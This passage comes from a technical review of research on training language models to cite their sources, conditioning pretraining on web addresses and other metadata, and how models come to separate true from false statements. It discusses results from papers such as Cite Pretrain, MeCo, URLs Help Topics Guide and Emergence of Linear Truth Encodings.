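Even with an identifier after every sentence, the model could cite test documents only if it had trained on several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. The main experiments use three versions, which increases the corpus from 5.7 million to 17.1 million tokens. Copying facts into other documents, instead of reordering sentences, improved the model's answers but not its citations. This comparison may understate copying's effect on citations, because a copied fact has several correct identifiers, and a score that accepts only one would count the others as errors.

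There is a likely reason why order matters, which the paper doesn't discuss. After the first sentence, the identifier is already in the document, so the model can copy it instead of recalling it. Only the first sentence forces the model to predict the identifier from a single fact. Shuffling gives more facts a turn in that position. If the three orders are random, the chance that a given fact in a document of n sentences comes first at least once is

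1 − (1 − 1/n)³.

This is about 58% for four sentences and 33% for eight. Copying would also help explain the paper's finding that documents with more facts are harder to cite, which Khalifa and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of a short identifier. The researchers could test the copying explanation by hiding earlier copies of the identifier within a document, as they already hide neighbouring documents, so that every sentence would provide useful practice.

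### Citing real documents

BioCite's sentences follow fixed templates, and its questions closely match them. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used about 392 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, Common Crawl pages, scientific papers and invented documents for the same task. They identify documents by title because models memorize titles far better than numbers. In a preliminary test, a small Llama model ranked the right title first for 53.3% of documents, but the right number for only 2.0%. When the trained models cite, they can choose only from titles in the corpus, so they can't make up a source.

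Huang and colleagues call Khalifa and colleagues' approach passive indexing. They add an active version, in which other language models write new training text. Each forward example is a question about a named document, with an answer drawn from its contents. Each backward example combines facts from two to four related documents, with a title cited after each claim. The two types together add 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original corpus.

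The table shows citation precision for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after instruction tuning. For the papers and invented documents, precision is the percentage of citations that match the designated source document. For the other two, it is the percentage of citations to documents that a separate model judged to support the claim.

| Additional pretraining | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
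| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title at the end of each chunk of text | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Forward examples | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Backward examples | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Both | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Repeating the title, which worked on BioCite, barely helps on real papers or the invented documents. The backward examples help most, as one would expect if the model needs training in going from a fact to an identifier. The forward examples don't test only the opposite direction, because some of their text also trains the model to predict a title from a fact. In the paper's printed sample, the questions mention a television series before the document's title, and the answers repeat the title among the facts.

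A further test on the invented documents supports the explanation of why an identifier at the end fails. After passive indexing, the model ranked the right title first for 27.0% of documents when given the full text, but for only 8.6% when given a question and the correct answer. More passes over the same text raised the first figure to 74.6% and lowered the second to 6.6%, which suggests that a model can memorize a document's identifier while barely learning to connect it to what the document states. With active indexing, the two figures were 95.2% and 66.4%.

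Guessing from the wording of titles can't explain most of this success. Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity to each question and answer, and the right title came 208th on average. Citation precision was 55.9% where the right title was among the most similar and 40.0% where it was among the least similar. But titles sometimes mislead the model. When asked how Boston was addressing its digital divide, it cited a document called "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which doesn't support the answer.

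The effect on perplexity differs from that on BioCite. Huang and colleagues trained a model on the invented documents alone and tested it on Wikipedia. Perplexity rose from 6.7 to 32.2 without titles and to 54.3 with a title at the end of each chunk. It was 39.8 with repeated titles, 60.2 with numbers and 26.5 with active indexing. The paper's discussion describes repeated titles as more harmful than single ones, but its perplexity figures show the opposite. Most of the damage seems to come from training on a narrow set of documents, and the more varied synthetic text used in active indexing reduces it. Accuracy on general trivia questions fell much less, from 56.0% to between 49% and 51% in all five cases.

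With active indexing, citation precision on the invented documents rose with model size, from 10.5% for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 30.8% for the one with 14 billion. Precision was also still rising when the synthetic text reached 16 times the size of the original. Huang and colleagues did not test models near the size of commercial ones, so it is unclear how far either trend continues.

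### Reporting a source without citation training

Wikipedia titles are easy to guess, because an article about a person or place usually has that name as its title. The 20.0% on Wikipedia in the first row of the table is therefore weak evidence that ordinary pretraining teaches a model where it learned things. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and no additional pretraining cited the right Wikipedia article for 59.6% of trivia questions but answered only 34.7% correctly. It often named a suitable article without knowing the answer, so those citations weren't memories of where it had learned the answer.

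GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, scored 23.0% on Wikipedia and zero on both Common Crawl and the scientific papers. The Common Crawl score is weak evidence about GPT-4.1's memory because Huang and colleagues had a language model write names for pages with missing or poor titles, and GPT-4.1 could not have known those names.

There is better evidence that models retain some information about when they learned a fact. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about one group of aliases and then on questions about another, with nothing in the text to indicate the stage. They then briefly trained the model to report the stage of some aliases, and it identified the stage of other aliases 79.8% of the time, against 50% by chance. The extra training taught the model to report a distinction it had already stored.

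A similar trace might reveal a source if the model were trained on different sources at different times, but a pretraining corpus usually mixes them. The trace is also much weaker for individual documents. When the researchers put every alias in both stages with different questions, linear probes identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time. Further training on a shuffled mixture removed this signal completely, but the signal for whole groups of aliases remained. Models may therefore retain information about roughly when they were trained on someone, but not about which document contained a particular fact.

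*Context or Knowledge* (2026) studies a simpler report, in which a model states whether its answer came from a document in the prompt or from its own knowledge. Its interventions suggest that the report depends partly on internal traces left while the model was answering, and not on rereading the document afterwards. The report can distinguish the prompt from the training data, but it doesn't identify which training source an answer came from.

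### Filtering answers by source

Reliable citations would let a developer discard answers from sources with a poor record, but the developer would have to judge the sources. To save money, Khalifa and colleagues propose applying source-aware training only to sources that people already consider reliable, such as Wikipedia.

Training on BioCite does not require the model to judge for itself which sources are reliable. All the sources are equally accurate, and each fact appears in only one document, so no question requires choosing between conflicting sources.

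Each fact in BioCite appears only once, so the document that supports an answer must also be the one that taught it to the model. On the web, where facts are repeated, a model could learn a rumour from a forum and cite a newspaper that later printed it. Readers could check the citation, but a filter that rejects answers citing forums would let this one through. Finding the documents that taught a model a fact is a separate problem, which Akyurek, Bolukbasi and colleagues call fact tracing in *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. Fact-tracing tools examine the model from outside and don't rely on its own report.

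A filter requires only the source, which may be easier for a model to learn than the exact document. *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data* (2023) gives each data provider a ten-token watermark, invisible to human readers, and trains a model to produce the watermarks along with its own text. A decoder then matches each watermark to its provider. This method, too, identifies a source without assessing its accuracy.

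An experiment could combine citation with the two conflicting sources from the job example. Researchers would train a model to cite kvrmto and zpwlqe equally often, while the untagged answers mostly matched kvrmto. They would then ask about people such as Ilke Barrowfen, who is a baker according to kvrmto and a plumber according to zpwlqe. They would record the share of "baker" answers and check whether the model cited the right source for each answer. If it cited zpwlqe whenever it answered "plumber", a filter could catch those answers even if the model gave each source's answer equally often.

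## Placing web addresses before documents in pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed putting a domain name before every pretraining document, by analogy with the special token that helped their models store useful biographies. This method, known as metadata conditioning, predates their proposal. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. Every training sequence began with a control code that named its origin, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. Documents from one collection of web pages also began with their full web address.

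The codes let a user choose what kind of text the model writes. The model continued the words "A knife" with a violent scene when given the code Horror, and with "is a tool and this one does the job well" when given the code Reviews. Users could also make up a web address, and the model would write text that matched the subject or date in it.

Keskar and colleagues also used the codes in reverse. For a passage x and a code c, the model gives the probability p(x|c), and Bayes' rule turns this into a ranking of sources:

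p(c|x) ∝ p(c) p(x|c).

The ranking shows which source a passage most resembles, but not where the model learned a fact, which the citation experiments were designed to recover.

### MeCo and its last tenth of training

CTRL always requires a code, but people who use a language model rarely supply one. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) address this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* with a method called MeCo, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown. For the first 90% of training, a line with the domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", precedes each document. The loss covers only the document's tokens, because training on the address slightly hurt the results in early trials. In the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on documents without addresses so that it can work without them.

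The researchers compared MeCo with standard pretraining at four model sizes and on three collections of web pages: C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM (a filtered version of RefinedWeb). The scores below are average percentages over ten benchmarks. Each prompt contains five worked examples (five-shot) and no web address.

| Parameters | Corpus | Training tokens | Standard | MeCo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
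| 600 million | DCLM | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 160 billion | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 160 billion | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

With standard pretraining on DCLM, the 1.6-billion-parameter model needed 240 billion tokens to reach a score of 56.7. MeCo reached the same score with 160 billion, 33% fewer.

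Each figure comes from a single training run. To estimate the noise, the researchers repeated the last tenth of one standard run with three different sets of documents, and the average score varied by only 0.1 points. But the three runs shared their first 90%, so this estimate misses most of the variation between independent runs. The average of the ten benchmarks, with 1,000 questions each, also has a sampling error of about half a point, although the error in the difference between two models is smaller if both answer the same questions. The consistency of the results is more convincing than any single gap, because all six comparisons favour MeCo, which would happen by chance one time in 64.

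MeCo's gain over standard training varies by benchmark. In the main comparison, it scored 5.2 points higher on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lower on three of the other benchmarks. It was also no better at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 13.3 against 13.2.

Without the cooldown, a model that saw an address before every document averaged only 50.3 on the address-free benchmarks, 5.4 points below standard training. Half of the drop came from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, where the score fell from 64.8 to 37.2. Scattering the plain documents throughout training worked nearly as well as a cooldown, with an average of 56.4.

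### Averaging over possible sources

A little probability theory helps explain both the benefit and the failure. Let c be the source of a document x. A model that doesn't see the source has to average over all the possibilities:

p(x) = Σ_c p(c) p(x|c).

For the next token x_t, given the text so far x_<t, this becomes

p(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_c p(c | x_<t) p(x_t | x_<t, c).

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second equation with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. The model has to predict how each site would continue the text and infer from the text which site it is reading. Suppose a certain word comes next with a probability of 0.6 on Wikipedia and 0.1 on Reddit. If the text so far makes both sites equally likely, the model should give the word a probability of 0.35. If the text makes Wikipedia 90% likely, the probability should be 0.55. With a tag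 that names Wikipedia, it should be 0.6 from the start, because the model no longer has to infer the site.

For an ideal model, the direct saving is small. The number of bits that the tag saves over a whole document is

log₂ p(x|c) − log₂ p(x) = log₂ [p(c|x) / p(c)] ≤ log₂ [1/p(c)].

English Wikipedia supplies 0.256% of the documents in DCLM, so seeing its domain name first can reduce a model's total loss on a Wikipedia page by at most 8.6 bits, however long the page is. Most of that reduction comes in the first few sentences, before the text reveals the source. A model early in training may gain more, because it is still bad at recognizing sources. But the bound makes it unlikely that MeCo helps simply by making documents easier to predict.

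The equations also suggest why a model might fail without the cooldown. If every document has a tag, the sum always reduces to one term, so the model is never trained to estimate p(c | x_<t), which it needs to do when a prompt has no tag. However, a prompt without a tag is also an unfamiliar input for such a model. A cooldown fixes both problems, so the results of Gao and colleagues can't separate their effects.

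### A corpus with a known hidden structure

With real web text, nobody knows exactly what a model should infer about a document's source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a synthetic corpus generated from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing symbols with strings of other symbols.

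Each document begins as a single symbol. At each of five levels, the rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so the final string has between 32 and 243 symbols. Each level has two alternative rule sets. For example, one might turn A into "B C" and the other into "C C B". A random choice at each level determines which set applies to the whole document, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. These five choices serve as the hidden source type.

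The tag listed none, one, three or all five of the choices. In the tagged conditions, half of the training documents had a blank tag, so the models still had plenty of practice with such documents. All the models were 12-layer transformers, and the researchers tested them on documents with blank tags.

Linear probes tested whether a model had inferred the rule sets from the text. Each probe took the average activations over five successive tokens as input and counted as correct only if it identified all the choices down to a given level. Five tokens into a document, probe accuracy was near chance for the models trained with three or five choices in the tag and notably higher for the model trained without tags. After 50 to 100 tokens, the gap had largely closed.

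In a second test, the researchers gave each model the first few symbols of a document and let it write the rest. The table shows the percentage of completed documents that were grammatical.

| Choices in the training tag | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
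| 5 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with a decomposition like the one above. Tags make it easier to learn how each grammar continues a text, p(x_t | x_<t, c), but harder to learn which grammar is in use, p(c | x_<t). When the prompt is long, the grammar is easy to recognize anyway, so only the benefit of the tags remains.

The harm to short prompts is much larger than the benefit to long ones. With prompts of 25 or 50 tokens, tags that listed one or three choices raised the score by 2 to 7 points, while tags that listed all five made no clear difference.

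One of the paper's measurements doesn't fit the explanation. If the tagged models were worse at recognizing the grammar early in a document, they should have been worse at predicting the next token there. But when tested without tags, all four models had losses within 0.0005 of each other at each of the five reported positions, including one only five tokens in. This is hard to reconcile with grammatical text falling from 81% to zero.

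The decoding method may be responsible. With a one-token prompt, one condition scored 20% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what one run at 100% and four at 0% would give. This suggests the models used greedy decoding and nearly all one-token prompts led to the same continuation. If so, the scores for very short prompts could depend on a few strings, and a slight difference in probabilities could turn success into failure. The grammar check also accepts documents that mix the two rule sets at a level, so a model can pass it without identifying the right set. The probes are therefore better evidence than the grammar scores that tags weaken a model's ability to infer the hidden source type.

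### Which labels help, and where to put them

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a similar dependence on prompt length in a model trained on web text. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In 90% of cases, a label came before the text. The label was the full web address, a score for educational value, or a topic and format such as "Health, Knowledge Article". In the other 10%, the label was empty.

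Only the address helped. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for the standard model. It matched the standard model after only 60 billion tokens. With no examples, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. This agrees with the grammar study, although worked examples show a model the form of the answer as well as the type of source.

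The same researchers could not reproduce the benefit of MeCo's schedule. When they trained with addresses for the first 90% of the run and without them for the rest, the average score was 46.7, the same as with standard training. They point to differences in the corpus, the models and the test software. The corpus seems a plausible cause, because a classifier had already removed pages it rated low in educational value, so the remaining sources probably differ less than those in a general crawl.

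*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the earlier study, revised the conclusion that only addresses help. It added finer versions of the other two labels and tested each label both before and after the document. These are the five-shot averages on the same nine benchmarks.

| Label | Before the document | After the document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
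| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Educational score, 3 levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Educational score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, open-ended | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five tokens that never change | 47.1 | Not tested |

Fan and colleagues conclude that a label placed before a document has to be fine-grained to help. The number of values the label can take can't be the only factor, because the two-digit score helped with at most 26 values (25 to 50), while the coarse topic label has 576 and did not help. Most of the differences are also half a point or less, and they could still be due to chance even though the researchers averaged three runs for each configuration that beat standard training.

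The last row is a control, because its five tokens are the same for every document and so carry no information about it. The model still gained 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the address. Fan and colleagues found that attention to these tokens varied with document quality, and they suggest that the model had learned to use them to track quality. Part of the benefit of metadata may therefore come from having extra tokens at the start of a document, whatever they contain.

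As in the citation experiments, a label at the end of a document trains the model to recognize the source from the text if the loss includes the label. The grammar study found this ability weakened, so labels at the end might repair it. In *Beyond URLs*, labels at the end helped in some cases, and the best of them matched the score of standard training after 80 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. But when quality labels were placed at the end, a two-digit score did worse than a three-level one. The researchers suspect that training focused too much on predicting the exact score, since the model's activations contained more information about a document's quality and less about its topic.

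*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes a third arrangement, in which each document follows a readable label that gives its type, language, domain and source. At first the loss includes both the label and the text. A later stage leaves the label out of the loss, on the hypothesis that the model has by then learned to use it. Gao and colleagues leave the label out from the beginning. Since nothing comes before the label, predicting it teaches the model how common each kind of document is but not how to recognize one.

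The studies also disagree about how much of the address matters. Gao and colleagues got almost the same result from the domain (56.7) as from the full address (56.8), while an ending such as "org" scored about half a point lower. In *Beyond URLs*, the domain alone scored 47.2, the part after the domain 46.9 and the full address 47.7. The part after the domain often summarizes the page, as in "wiki/Bill_Gates", and Fan and colleagues think models copy words from it. This would explain why only the full address made the training loss fall visibly faster. The limit of 8.6 bits doesn't apply to a full address, because it identifies a single page and not just a site.

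Combining labels has not worked so far. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, adding the three-level score to the address reduced the average from 47.8 to 46.1, below that of standard training. In *Beyond URLs*, adding the two-digit score gave an early lead that disappeared by the end of training.

In one ablation, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, always the same string for the same domain, and the average score stayed at 56.7. Tags therefore work without recognizable words such as "Wikipedia" or "forum", as long as they show which documents belong together, just as the random tags in the fine-tuning experiments grouped statements by source. Short descriptions written by another language model, such as "technology leader biography", worked about as well, with an average of 56.6, but writing them took roughly as much computation as training the model.

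### Adding a domain to the prompt

An address in the prompt can also affect a model trained with addresses, even after a cooldown. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable domain for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, without trying alternatives. These domains raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7 to 57.2. The standard model, trained without addresses, gained 0.1 points.

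The researchers also compared two real domains, this time with no worked examples in the prompt. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and the other was Fact Monster, a trivia site.

| Domain in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
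| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The difference between the Fact Monster and 4chan results may reflect the format of the sites' text rather than their reliability. On CommonsenseQA, most of the 7.3-point gap comes from the gain with Fact Monster, and the 4chan domain lowers the score by only 1.1 points. A trivia site contains many short questions followed by answers, much like the benchmarks, so its name may help by indicating what kind of text to expect. Comparing two trivia sites that differ in accuracy would separate the effect of format from that of reliability.

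Starting from en.wikipedia.org also made both models' texts less toxic, and the reduction was greater for MeCo. The researchers sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with an automatic classifier of toxic comments. An encyclopedia is less abusive than the average web page whether or not its facts are right, so this result doesn't measure reliability either.

A label can also pull a model towards false statements. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues amplified the influence of a label at test time. If ℓ₀ is the model's score for a token with an empty label and ℓ_c is its score with label c, they used

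ℓ₀ + γ(ℓ_c − ℓ₀).

Setting γ to 1 gives the model's ordinary response to the label, and larger values exaggerate that response. With the label "Fashion & Beauty, Personal Blog" and γ = 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar's assassins killed him because of "his taste in makeup". At γ = 4, it wrote that he was killed for wearing too much jewelry.

Naming a respectable source didn't prevent such errors. Given the address of Medical Xpress, a medical news site, and the opening "Paris is known for", the model credited the city with the discovery of insulin, which took place in Toronto. These are single examples from a small model under exaggerated settings, but they show that a source label can give text the expected subject matter and tone without making it accurate.

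### Whether the better domain wins by default

None of these metadata-conditioning studies includes the central test of the TechNews experiment, in which contradictory facts were placed under domains of known reliability and the model was then asked about them without a domain being named. In the results with Fact Monster and 4chan, the prompt names the source.

The equation for untagged text gives a reason for doubt. For a question q and an answer a, it becomes

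p(a|q) = Σ_c p(c|q) p(a|q, c).

The weight on each source is the probability that the question comes from that kind of source, and it doesn't depend on how often the source is right. Suppose that forums repeat a misconception and encyclopedias correct it. If a casually worded question is 80% likely to come from a forum, a model that follows the equation exactly gives the misconception a probability of 0.8. MeCo's cooldown doesn't change this, because the plain documents come from the same mixture of sites. A model would favour the accurate source only if it had learned something more, such as that documents elsewhere tend to agree with that source.

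Gao and colleagues proposed two hypotheses about why MeCo helps but tested neither. The model may learn to prioritize documents from useful sources, or it may form better-organized representations of the corpus without learning anything about quality. The results with random strings are compatible with both, since a model could learn a source's record of accuracy under any name. The success of the generated topics fits the second hypothesis better, because a topic has no such record. However, the instructions for writing the topics also asked for the genre or source, and some of the topics, such as "gaming forum", describe a type of site.

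A direct test would repeat the TechNews experiment in pretraining, with two random domain strings as the sources and a cooldown before the questions. The researchers would also need to train a second model on the same documents without addresses to see whether the addresses made any difference.

The closest existing work, *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), concerns facts that differ from country to country. It pretrained models with up to 3 billion parameters on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. For some of the models, each article's web address, country and continent came before the text. *MAPLE* then tested the models on 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. It asked each question for two countries and counted how often the model favoured the right answer for both.

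When the prompt gave the country and continent, a model with 1 billion parameters switched correctly on 6.04% of the questions after ordinary training and 7.78% after training with the labels. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 21.36% and 24.13%. Training with labels therefore made the models better at connecting competing answers to the right places, but by less than three percentage points. Each model was trained only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance. In a separate comparison based on perplexity, the web address alone provided most of the benefit.

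The competing answers in this experiment are all true in their own countries, so the model has no better source to prefer. Without a country in the prompt, the two versions of a question are identical, so the model can't switch answers and the score is zero by design. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report which country's answer the models gave by default, or whether the labels changed it.

Of the benchmarks that Gao and colleagues used, TruthfulQA comes closest to testing what a model believes when the prompt names no source, because its questions are ones that people often answer with a popular misconception. MeCo raised the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score on all three corpora, by 3.3 points on DCLM, 2.2 on RefinedWeb and 7.5 on C4. At the other three model sizes, it lowered the score by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The benchmark is also a poor guide to what a model has learned about sources.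 During standard training on DCLM, the score fell from 39.1 after 16 billion tokens to 35.2 after 160 billion, while the average over all ten benchmarks rose by seven points. In the comparison of training schedules, the model without a cooldown had the highest TruthfulQA score, 41.0, but the lowest average.

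## Telling true from false statements by how they agree

In the fine-tuning experiments with tags, a string identified the source of each statement, and the model could learn from corroborating documents which source to prefer. Without corroborating documents, a model can still learn which statements tend to occur together. A source that is right about one subject may usually be right about others, and a document that contains one error may contain more. Experiments with several synthetic corpora test how well a model can use such patterns to separate true statements from false ones.

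### Agents with shared habits

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model groups the sources of its training text by what they have in common. The paper calls a source an agent and a group of similar agents a persona. If the truthful agents form a persona, a model that recognizes one of them can expect that agent to be truthful even on subjects the agent never covered in the training text.

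The researchers tested this idea with invented arithmetic operators. Each has two possible meanings, and the researchers choose one at random to count as true. If addition is the true meaning and subtraction the false one, "3 op 2 = 5" is true and "3 op 2 = 1" is false. Each training example consists of an agent's name, which serves as a source tag, and an equation. Nothing in the corpus indicates which meaning is true. Truthful agents use the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20%.

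The main test has seven agents and four operators. In training, agents A, B and C use all four operators, while D to G use only the first three. The researchers then ask the model how D to G would each use the fourth. D is untruthful on all three of its operators, G is truthful on all three, and E and F are mixed. In one version of the corpus, A and B are truthful on every operator and C on none. In the other, A, B and C are each truthful on two operators, with little overlap.

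Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on both versions, ten times each. In the first version, the models tended to give the true answer for G on the fourth operator and the false answer for D. In the second, they mostly gave the false answer for G, although G had been truthful on everything in training. The agent most similar to G was truthful on two of the same operators but untruthful on the fourth, and the models extended that pattern to G. The paper plots these probabilities but does not give their exact values.

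Truthfulness therefore carried over to a new operator only if it was correlated across operators among the agents that used all four. But "true" is a label the experimenters assigned. If they swapped the labels in the first version, A and B would become the untruthful agents, while the training text and the model's answers would stay the same. The model has learned which meanings occur together, and nothing in the text marks one set as better.

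The researchers also used linear probes on the last layer to study how the model arrives at an answer. For all four agents, the probes recovered a digit of the true answer with 92–100% accuracy and a digit of the false answer with 79–96%. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48% and 25%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and then picks one according to the agent. However, even a truthful agent sometimes gives the false answer, so a good predictor has to put some probability on both. The last layer would therefore probably contain both answers even if the model took the agent into account from the start.

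In another test, probes predicted whether the model's next answer would be true, using operators that were not in the probes' training data. They did better when two of four agents were truthful on everything than when each of the four was truthful on a separate set of operators. But the two corpora also differ in how many equations are true. About half are true in the first, and no more than about 30% in the second, because at most one agent is truthful on any operator. The probes' scores are F1 scores, which depend on this proportion.

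Their evidence from a pretrained model is mixed. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an open model trained to follow instructions, on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. The researchers attribute the improvement to a truthful persona because the questions are about unrelated facts. They also note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, patterns a model could learn without such a persona. On 83 questions from a different collection of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it from 54% to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads to new questions is therefore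 stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

### Authors without names

The arithmetic corpus names the agent behind each equation. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a simpler corpus without names, an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believes one set of propositions, the second believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each document lists ten propositions from a single author. Andreas trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on 10,000 of these documents.

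A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. That is about the highest accuracy possible if each proposition is one token and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. Under those assumptions, an author of the third type has a 1 in 16 chance of taking all of the first five propositions from one set, so that the document looks like a more consistent author's. Those cases alone limit accuracy to 97.9%.

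A source tag would make this inference unnecessary, as a web address does in pretraining. Without a tag, under the same assumptions, the odds that the author believes only the first set rather than both are 2 to 1 after one proposition from that set and 32 to 1 after five.

Identifying the author doesn't make the network favor one author over another. When it generated its own documents, 31% were consistent with the first set of beliefs, 33% were consistent with the second, and 36% mixed the two. Each document followed the habits of one type of author, but overall the network didn't treat either set of beliefs as the correct one.

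### Two phases of learning

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give false statements a different structure. Each of their training examples contains two statements, such as "The capital city of France is Paris" and "Churchill's nationality is British", reduced to four tokens:

x y x′ y′.

Here x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are their attributes. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the program draws both at random from all possible attributes. The two statements therefore tend to be true or false together. The corpus has no tags, and a statement counts as true if its attribute is the one that usually follows its subject.

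Once a model has memorized the correct attributes, it can use the first statement to judge how far to rely on its memory for the second. With many possible attributes, this saves approximately

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per example. The saving is a full bit at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, the value in the main experiment. That experiment had 512 subjects and 512 attributes. After a false first statement, an ideal predictor should lower the probability of the memorized second attribute from about 99% to 0.2%.

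The researchers trained a transformer with a single attention layer, and it learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorized the correct attributes and gave them more than 99% of the time on true examples. It was just as confident in the memorized answer when the first statement was false as when it was true. A linear probe began to distinguish true first statements from false ones only at around 7,500 batches, after about a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in its memorized answer after a false first statement.

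The delay makes sense because a model can't recognize a mismatch until it has learned what should match. The weak incentive may also contribute, since the second phase came later when false examples were rarer. The second phase still occurred at ρ = 0.999, but when every example was true, the model had not learned the distinction by the end of training.

The linear separation depends on a normalization step, which rescales the model's internal vector to a standard length. Before this step, the attention layer adds together its representations of the subject x and the attribute y. The model learns representations that largely cancel when the attribute is correct and leave a remainder when it is not.

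In a two-component example, the first component of the vector is always 1 and the second is the remainder. A true pair gives (1, 0), and two false pairs might give (1, 2) and (1, −2). No straight line can put the true point on one side and both false points on the other, because the true point lies midway between them. After rescaling to length 1, the true vector is still (1, 0), but the false ones become about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89), so a cutoff of 0.7 on the first component separates true from false. Rescaling also makes the model more confident after a true opening, because true pairs give shorter vectors, which are stretched more, including the part that points to the memorized answer.

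This mechanism works without any difference in style or vocabulary between true and false statements. But the false attributes are random, so the correct attribute is the only one a model could memorize for each subject. If the false examples instead followed a second fixed list of one attribute per subject, the model would still benefit from telling the two kinds of example apart. Like Andreas's network, it would then have two consistent sets of beliefs and could choose between them only by their frequencies.

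### How much of this appears in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary small transformers and short English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of facts, and saw the same two phases. They then tested Llama 3 8B, which was trained on natural text. The model assigned the correct completion of a factual sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its activations in the direction that separates true from false sentences restored some of that probability.

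The training of Pythia-6.9B fits the two phases less neatly. Its developers released checkpoints from throughout training, and the researchers tested these with prompts that each contained four factual statements, varying whether the context was true or false. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of correct completions rose from 24% to 88%. Over the same period, a probe for whether the context was true improved from 0.59 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two abilities developed together for most of training, and the researchers found no sign that normalization caused the separation between true and false contexts. They present their mechanism as one of several that could exist in large models.

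They also checked whether falsehoods cluster in real text, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record how the article presents an event. A news report that accurately describes a concert as cancelled contains a "certainly false" event without making a false claim. The clustering may show that some articles describe more events that didn't happen, so it is weak evidence about unreliable sources.

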